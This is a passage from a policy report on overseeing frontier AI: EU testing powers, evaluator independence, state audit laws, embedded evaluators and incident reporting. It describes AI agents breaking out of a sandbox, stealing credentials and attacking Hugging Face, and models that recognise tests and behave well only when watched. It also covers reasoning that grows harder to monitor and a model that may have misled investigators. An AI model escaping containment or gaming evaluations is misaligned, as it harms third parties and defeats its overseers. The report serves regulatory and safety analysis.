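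Employee-level access is probably the most useful item, because the company's safety staff often work with versions that customers never see. If they have a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, the Commission can ask for it too. The regulation doesn't expressly mention versions without safeguards, nor does it mention further training, which worked best at recovering hidden abilities in AISI's experiments. Its list is open-ended, so the Commission can name both in its decision, and would be wise to, because the company could otherwise argue that it had provided everything the decision specified.

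The company must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Blocking the testers' prompts with a filter would be such a constraint, as would suspending their accounts for breaking the terms of service. The word "materially" leaves room for reasonable precautions, such as requiring the testers to work on a secure machine.

The Commission may require the company to disable any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the testers' prompts would learn what the Commission suspected, and could train the model to answer those prompts better before the evaluation ended. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, and will object to losing them while outsiders have access to their most valuable files. The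 phrase "to the extent necessary" suggests a compromise in which the company stops recording prompts and answers but still records who connected and how much data left its systems.

The regulation limits how long the company can take to give access to the model, but it sets no minimum period for testing. The Commission could set the length of access as a condition in its decision, and it should, given how much evaluators under voluntary agreements have complained about short deadlines.

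### Who does the testing

The AI Office can run an evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a list of those who qualify, and appoint from it later without repeating the selection process. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or buy the work through a public tender. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

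The AI Act requires experts to be independent of every AI provider. To judge this, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider. It must also consider contracts with the company under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluation work for the Commission. Each expert declares their interests and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

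A strict application of these rules would exclude many of the best evaluators. Frontier developers don't publish the weights of their most capable models, so evaluators usually gain experience with unreleased models by signing an agreement with a developer. METR tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 under such agreements. As the regulation is worded, a recent contract with OpenAI would count against METR even if the Commission wanted it to evaluate a model from Mistral. The text doesn't distinguish paid contracts from unpaid ones, so an unpaid access agreement might count as well. Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models very small even before these rules exclude anyone.

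The regulation leaves the Commission some discretion, because it must take these ties "into account" but no single tie automatically disqualifies an expert. If the Commission is lenient, however, it risks appointing evaluators that depend on contracts from developers and may hesitate to write a damning report about a former or potential client. The 12-month rule covers only past ties, and nothing in the regulation stops an expert from signing a contract with the company the day after the evaluation ends.

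Using the scientific panel is one way to avoid conflicts of interest, since its members serve in a personal capacity and the Commission has already examined their independence. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, they include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But a few professors can't replace a laboratory with its own engineers and test environments. The best arrangement may be a mixed team, in which a firm with older or more distant ties to developers runs the tests and panel members without such ties design them and check the results.

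Companies whose models carry systemic risk also need their own outside evaluators, and the AI Office wants to score those evaluators on qualification and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants asked it to clarify, among other things, how to score financial and managerial independence. A graded scale would suit the Commission's own experts better than a yes-or-no test, although these scores aren't meant for them.

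A company can send the Commission reasoned observations about an expert it considers unsuitable. The Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard makes it hard for a company to have a competent critic removed.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, which fell into two categories, within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August.

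One set, on safety and security, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The office asked how the companies protect their models, how outside evaluators test them and how the companies monitor them after release. It enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

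The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. It went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq reports more than 30 such companies and Virkkunen about 20. These requests have little to do with safety, but they show that the office will use its formal powers when a company doesn't engage.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading, because companies may legally ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, but the Commission can fine them for ignoring an Article 91 request about the underlying model.

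On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. According to Constantin, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same topics, so some of the October coverage may describe questions the companies had already received.

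The office sent the two companies a narrower set of questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The scientific panel helped write them. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

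The main weakness of Article 91 is that a request can't produce records a company never kept, though a fine can push the company to hand over what it knows. Virkkunen explained the second round by telling ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes didn't know themselves what their agents were doing.

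OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's requests for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, no Article 92 evaluation had begun.

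Formal proceedings are the route to a fine, but they would not necessarily include an evaluation. The Commission can evaluate a model before opening proceedings, and it can fine a company without testing its model. In this case it may learn more from documents than from testing the model. A test in December can show what the model can do, but not who configured the test environment in July or who ignored an alert. Access to the hosting infrastructure might help the Commission check whether the company has since repaired the environment.

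Some campaigners want the office to go further. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy and safety, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. An evaluation would be the most direct way to verify claims about what a model can and can't do.

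### An American company under an order

Suppose a company in Texas releases a model in January 2027 and sells it to European banks. The AI Act applies because the company offers the model in the EU, wherever its offices and computers are. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk because the company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train it. The company says that an outside firm spent a week testing the model for cyberattacks and found nothing alarming. In February, a bank complains that the model tried to escape a restricted part of the bank's network.

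The AI Office begins with a dialogue and learns that the outside firm tested the model only with its safeguards on. It then sends a request under Article 91 for the test records and any results with the safeguards off, and gives the company three weeks to reply. The company truthfully replies that it has no such results, so the Commission can't fine it for a misleading answer. But the office still doesn't know how dangerous the model is or whether the company assessed the risk properly, which gives it the first ground for an evaluation.

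After the AI Office consults the AI Board, the Commission adopts a decision. In it, the Commission requests access to the version of the model on sale and to one without safeguards, with permission to train the second one further. The company must provide access to both within ten working days, maintain it for six weeks, supply enough capacity for 60,000 responses and stop logging the testers' prompts.

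The Commission appoints a professor from the scientific panel and a testing firm from its standing list. The company objects that the firm worked for a rival developer nine months earlier. The Commission has to consider that work, but it may decide that the firm is independent enough to keep.

The testers can work from Brussels on machines in Texas, so no European official has to enter the United States. If the company refuses, the Commission can only fine it and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in Europe; it can't seize the servers. The company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

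The Commission also lacks a general power to inspect a developer's premises to evaluate a model. Mondaq reports that the Commission can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which include products that a company builds on its own model. If the Texan company also sold a chatbot, the office could use these powers to investigate the chatbot.

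The hardest case would be if the White House asked the company not to share the model with foreign testers, as it did with AISI in September. The AI Act makes no exception for such a request, so the company would have to defy either the White House or the EU, or stop selling the model in Europe. Bloomberg notes that even the planned proceedings could increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

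### Models outside the European market

The legal case for an order is much weaker if the model isn't on sale in Europe. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, it was offering the model only to a set of American organisations, and the Commission would have had difficulty ordering access in the same situation. Developers also use their newest models internally for weeks or months before anyone can buy them. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exemption covers the summer's incidents.

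Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who disagrees with the lawyers. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On the wording alone, the lawyers have the better argument. The Act exempts activity before a model is placed on the market, which means supplying it commercially, and a model that breaks into a company's servers hasn't been supplied to anyone. Still, it would be odd if a company could avoid the Act because its model attacked European firms before going on sale.

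The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strong if the model that escaped was already on the market, since the exemption covers only testing before release. It could also apply to an unreleased version of a model on the market, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model.

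The Commission would find it harder to order access to a wholly new model that the company has never offered to customers. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The Commission could argue that a company whose AI agents write its everyday code is using the model for more than research. The EU's courts would have to decide, and they have not yet had such a case.

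The EU has the right to test AI models, but that right may not cover models used only internally. California's SB 53 expressly requires companies to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it gives the state no right to test the models. Until a court or legislator settles whether the EU's right applies before release, the Commission can be sure of compelled access only afterward. AISI often gets access earlier because companies agree to it, so the EU still needs voluntary arrangements if it wants to find dangers before customers do.

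Companies that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The delay may not matter much at the frontier, where newer models have overtaken these older ones. It could matter more if a company argued that a product released in 2026 was only an update of a model from early 2025. The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model, which helps it reach internal versions, would support that argument.

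### Trade secrets and stolen weights

A company can't refuse access on the grounds that its code or weights are trade secrets. The law protects those secrets by limiting what the Commission and its experts may do with them. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must assess whether experts have, or can use, suitable security protocols before appointing them.

If the Commission opens proceedings, a company accused of breaking the Act may see the evidence against it, which could include documents from a competitor or an outside evaluator. The Commission can show the full documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not pass them on to the company. In exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them. Anyone who claims that a document contains business secrets may have to justify the claim, and may lose the protection if they don't.

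These rules deal with disclosure better than with theft. The regulation requires experts to maintain "appropriate" security but doesn't define it. A state that wanted a frontier model's weights would attack whoever guarded them worst, and a university computer would be an easier target than the developer's own data centre. The Commission can avoid most of this risk by testing the model where it already is, as Casper and colleagues proposed. The regulation allows this because it provides for access and doesn't require the company to hand over a copy. The experts would still need to know that the model on the company's machines was the one named in the decision. They could check this by comparing its answers, or a digital fingerprint of its weights, with those of the version on sale.

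### Models that recognise a test

A legal order that binds a company can't make its model behave during a test as it does in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Developers have since released far more capable models, which may well be better at telling tests from real use.

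If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, an evaluation can find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, and the company can cite the result in its defence. Disabling the logs doesn't prevent this, because it hides the test only from the company. According to TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that assessing models was increasingly hard because they had become so advanced, and that it took great expertise and enough time.

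The Commission's right to inspect and change the state of the system may help more. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing internal patterns associated with being tested made the model misbehave more often in some tests. An evaluator could try the same under an access decision, but not through an ordinary API. The method isn't conclusive, since altering a model's internal state can disturb it in other ways, so testers need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

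Evaluators can also make their tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks, and the company's own records would be a good source of these. Under Article 91, the AI Office could ask how the company monitors the model in use and what it has found, then compare those findings with the model's behaviour in tests. If a model never tried to leave its environment in 300 test runs but tried twice in a month of ordinary work, the tests missed that behaviour.

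Further training can often show that a model can write a working cyberattack, even if the model tries to hide the ability. It is much harder to establish whether the model would launch one unprompted when it believes nobody is watching, which is the question the summer's incidents raised. For now, finding such behaviour in an evaluation is strong evidence against a company, but finding none should count for much less in its favour.

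## Independent audits and evaluators placed inside companies

A regulator with few technical staff can let private experts do much of the checking. Auditors usually come once a year, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. As of July 2026, Illinois' SB 315 was the only American AI law requiring outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). No American law yet requires embedded evaluators, though Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them.

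### An audit under the Illinois law

Consider again the developer that promised two weeks of outside testing but allowed five days, and released its model before its safety committee met. Suppose this happens in March 2029, when Illinois' audit duty has been in force for a year.

The company chooses its own auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have shown competence, including by having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired such specialists could qualify.

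The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for sampling records and testing internal controls, but those standards don't cover how to judge a test of a model's hacking ability. The auditor can judge such a test only against the company's framework and the section of the act that requires it. The audit covers only that section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported incidents to the state or protected whistleblowers.

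To check the March release, the auditor would want the testers' contract, the logs of their access, the committee's minutes and the release approval. The act grants access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but doesn't mention interviews or access to the model itself. The company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets but leave the auditor with little evidence if the company later disputes what a document contained.

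The auditor then has to decide whether the company "substantially complied", and describe any material deviation, the company's reasons and possible improvements. The company might argue that five intensive days were as good as two ordinary weeks. The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so a lenient auditor could accept this, while a stricter one would object that the framework specified a number and the company missed it. The company would find it harder to excuse the committee's late meeting.

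The company receives the auditor's report first. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself but must explain them. Officials who ask for access get the report subject to the same redactions, so the attorney general would probably need a subpoena to see the rest. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

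Illinois doesn't require a company to act on a bad audit report. The attorney general can sue the company for breaking its framework, using the auditor's signed findings as evidence, but if the state doesn't sue, the same findings could appear again the following year. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Under that act, a platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Illinois could add the same duty without writing any safety standards of its own.

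Illinois legislators wrote some of the provisions in response to requests from the industry. The Daily Herald reported that they clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets after hearing from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Republican senators and the emergency management agency. The legislators also postponed the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

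### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors but not to require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, the first will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the law's text and earlier drafts.

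A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of this definition that applied only to audits required by a state statute, and SB 53 requires none. The final, wider definition would probably cover an auditor whom a company hired to honour the White House accord, if the audit examined controls that SB 53 also requires.

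Registration doesn't prove an auditor's competence. Each auditor supplies its certifications, methods and a description of its services, which the agency publishes with a notice that California doesn't endorse the firm. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the register. The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

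California's most useful requirement may be that auditors list in their reports anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gap in the evidence or access. If the company in the example withheld its committee's minutes, the auditor would have to record that. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

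The second law, SB 813, creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organizations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also decide when to suspend a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

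A company gains little legal protection by hiring a designated organization. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The bill originally offered much more protection. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This was close to the system of licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

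Companies have less reason to seek certification without the presumption, but it could have let a lenient certifier protect a careless company from claims by people it had injured. Legislators were probably right to drop it, at least until there is evidence that certified models cause less harm.

Other legislators are considering the same model. DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license verification organizations and require large frontier developers to hire them. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system would work.

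### When the company picks and pays its auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they leave out to keep their access and contracts. Both states' laws forbid a fee that depends on the result, but neither removes this pressure, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

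California goes further than Illinois in one respect by forbidding auditors to assess their own work. In Illinois, the firm that ran the five days of testing could apparently also audit whether the testing was adequate. California also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have stopped them from joining the company for a year afterwards, but legislators removed that rule.

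Evaluators can depend on a company for more than fees. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI donated the roughly $400,000 of computing credits the work used, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but OpenAI could have limited the inquiry by donating less.

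The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and their factories polluted less.

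Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. It is also easier to measure smoke a second time than to recheck how seriously a safety committee conducted a review. The experiment is still strong evidence that auditors report differently when the company they audit no longer controls their appointment.

Regulators could assign auditors to AI companies too, but officials would need to know which firm suits which developer, and a government could send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked. Before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage bonds while the bonds' sellers were paying them. Congress later told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for assigning the agencies, but the commission never adopted one. A regulator could reduce the risk of favouritism by choosing at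 random among qualified firms, as the Gujarat researchers did.

If the fees were pooled, no auditor would be paid by just one company. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Someone would have to set each company's share and decide how much auditing is enough, and a voluntary fund would shrink whenever a company left. Illinois could solve part of this with the proportional fee it will charge large developers for administering SB 315. Legislators could raise the fee and pay the auditors from it. But if each company still chose its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to please it.

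Forced rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. American accounting rules require audit firms to replace the partner in charge of a listed company's audit every five years, and the Digital Services Act stops a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. SB 315 sets no limit. Rotation also has drawbacks. A new auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and because so few firms are qualified, a developer might have to replace a good auditor with a poor one. Requiring a new lead auditor but not a new firm seems a better start.

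Liability would discourage auditors from being lenient. Under SB 315, only developers face penalties, while California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the attorney general. If victims could sue an auditor for a careless report, a large accounting firm could insure itself, but a small non-profit might leave the field. The remaining auditors might fill their reports with qualifications to protect themselves. Penalizing only knowingly false or reckless findings would keep most of the benefit and drive away fewer good evaluators.

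### Evaluators who stay

A yearly audit can come months after the events it is meant to catch. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in July 2026. An auditor arriving the following spring could have established who saw the alerts, but an evaluator already inside the company with access to them might have raised the alarm in time.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators that September, in Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute only a few days earlier. She thinks both decisions could have been sincere, but regulators shouldn't have to depend on companies' good faith. Anthropic repeated the commitment in its October stock-market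 filing.

METR says one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside evaluators can therefore find real flaws when they work within a company. But this test lasted only three weeks and covered only some of the systems, and a company can decline to invite a tester back.

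The promises will mean most if the companies put the terms in writing: who appoints the evaluator, which systems and meetings the evaluator can access, how long the appointment lasts, and with whom the evaluator may share findings. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Using several groups would make it harder for a company to avoid criticism by replacing one evaluator.

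Governments are considering whether to make such access compulsory. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and set standards for an adequate audit. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The European Commission can already order access to evaluate a particular model, but a permanent team with a view of the whole company would probably need the company's consent or a new law.

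An embedded evaluator should also not be the company's employee. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei offered the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft as a model for AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But the agency delegates much of its checking to engineers employed by the manufacturers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, congressional investigators found that some Boeing engineers who represented the agency had known of problems and not reported them to it.

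### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The United States has stationed public officials inside private companies for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assigns teams of examiners full-time to the largest ones.

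| | NRC resident inspectors | OCC examiners at large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Immediate access equal to that of regular plant employees; staff may not announce an inspector's arrival | Power to examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath |
| Who pays | The plant, through fees set by the agency | The bank, through charges set by the agency |
| Rotation | Normally no more than seven years at one plant | Lead examiner normally changes every five years |

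In both industries the company pays for its own inspection, but it can't choose the inspector, negotiate the fee or end the visit. This suggests that who pays an auditor matters less than whether the company can withhold the payment. An AI company, by contrast, can ask an embedded evaluator to leave.

Resident inspectors have still missed serious dangers. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. The NRC's inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information, although signs of the leak had been visible for years. The NRC had also let the plant run several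 weeks past the date by which it had wanted an inspection. Its inspector general found that concern for the owner's finances had influenced that decision.

Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized, to meet sales targets. The OCC's own 2017 review found that its examiners had learned in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive schemes. The examiners raised the complaints with a senior executive, but the review found no record that they then investigated the cause. The OCC first fined the bank over the accounts in 2016.

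The inspectors in these cases had more legal power than any AI evaluator has been offered, and the warning signs had reached them. But they either failed to recognize the danger or stopped pursuing it once the company answered them. Embedded evaluators will need outside specialists who can interpret odd findings, and a written duty to pass on serious warnings so that nobody can settle the matter in a friendly conversation.

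Banking also has a rule about examiners' next jobs that AI auditing lacks. After the lead examiner of Riggs Bank took a senior job there in 2002, Congress made senior examiners wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they had recently supervised. AI evaluators could be more tempted than bank examiners were to join the companies they evaluate, because developers pay far more than non-profits and hire from the same small group of people. A similar ban would make evaluation work less attractive unless someone paid evaluators during the year they had to wait.

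### What a check on process leaves out

A company can follow every step of its framework and still release a dangerous model, because the required tests may target the wrong danger or be too weak to detect a real one. Compulsory audits may encourage this kind of compliance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

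Some of the most important decisions in a safety assessment are judgements that no rule settles. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI scored refusals this way consistently, but whether this is the right way to score them is a scientific question. Another company could answer it differently and still pass its audit.

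The same document reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended. Minutes and access logs cannot establish that disposition, so an auditor could check only that the right people had considered the evidence before approving the release.

Timing and sampling also limit audits. A report finished in December may describe a model that the company replaced in August. If the auditor examines only a sample of releases, a company can pass the audit while cutting corners on the rest.

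A regulator could narrow these gaps by requiring the auditor to choose a few of the company's safety tests and have an independent evaluator rerun them on the released model, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. If the scores differed, the auditor would have found a problem it couldn't have found from the paperwork. Matching scores would be a reason to trust the company's results more, although a model that can recognise a test might behave equally well both times.

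## How evaluation results and incident reports reach regulators

A regulator can respond to a failed test or an escaped model only after hearing about it. Developers publish some safety information when they release a model and send some to an authority in confidence. A few laws also require them to report serious incidents. Employees can report what their employer leaves out, and governments can pass on what they receive.

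### What companies publish and what they send in confidence

A developer's system card describes a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lets the developer use this document as the transparency report it must publish by the day of release. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 gives no official a right to read that version, so the attorney general would probably need a subpoena.

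In the EU, a company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a full report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim version first. The public gets at most a summary of the report, but the company can redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it.

These reports accompany a release, so they may come too late for a model the company already uses internally. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. Developers file them through a secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration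 Center* page, where the public can also report incidents.

The summaries could give the state an early view of the most capable models, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments behind them. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that this kind of reporting duty rewards companies for assessing less. The problem is somewhat limited because a company would break the law if it skipped an assessment promised in its framework.

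Lawmakers took the internal assessments out of the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Cal OES may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know.

### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
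- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

This leaves a large gap. If a foreign state stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet harmed anyone with them, the developer would not have to tell California.

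New York and Illinois use the same definition. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a broader one. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped the broader definition when they aligned the act with SB 53.

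| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible a year later |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What counts | The four forms above | Same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
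| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. They apply only to signatories, while other companies must report "without undue delay". In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

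A Californian incident report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. Signatories of the EU's Code must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

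The expert group that advised California's governor warned in June 2025 that "adverse events" would be hard to define and that governments might lack the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). If the definition is broad and too few people read the reports, regulators could miss the serious cases. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a few extra reports should be manageable.

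### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

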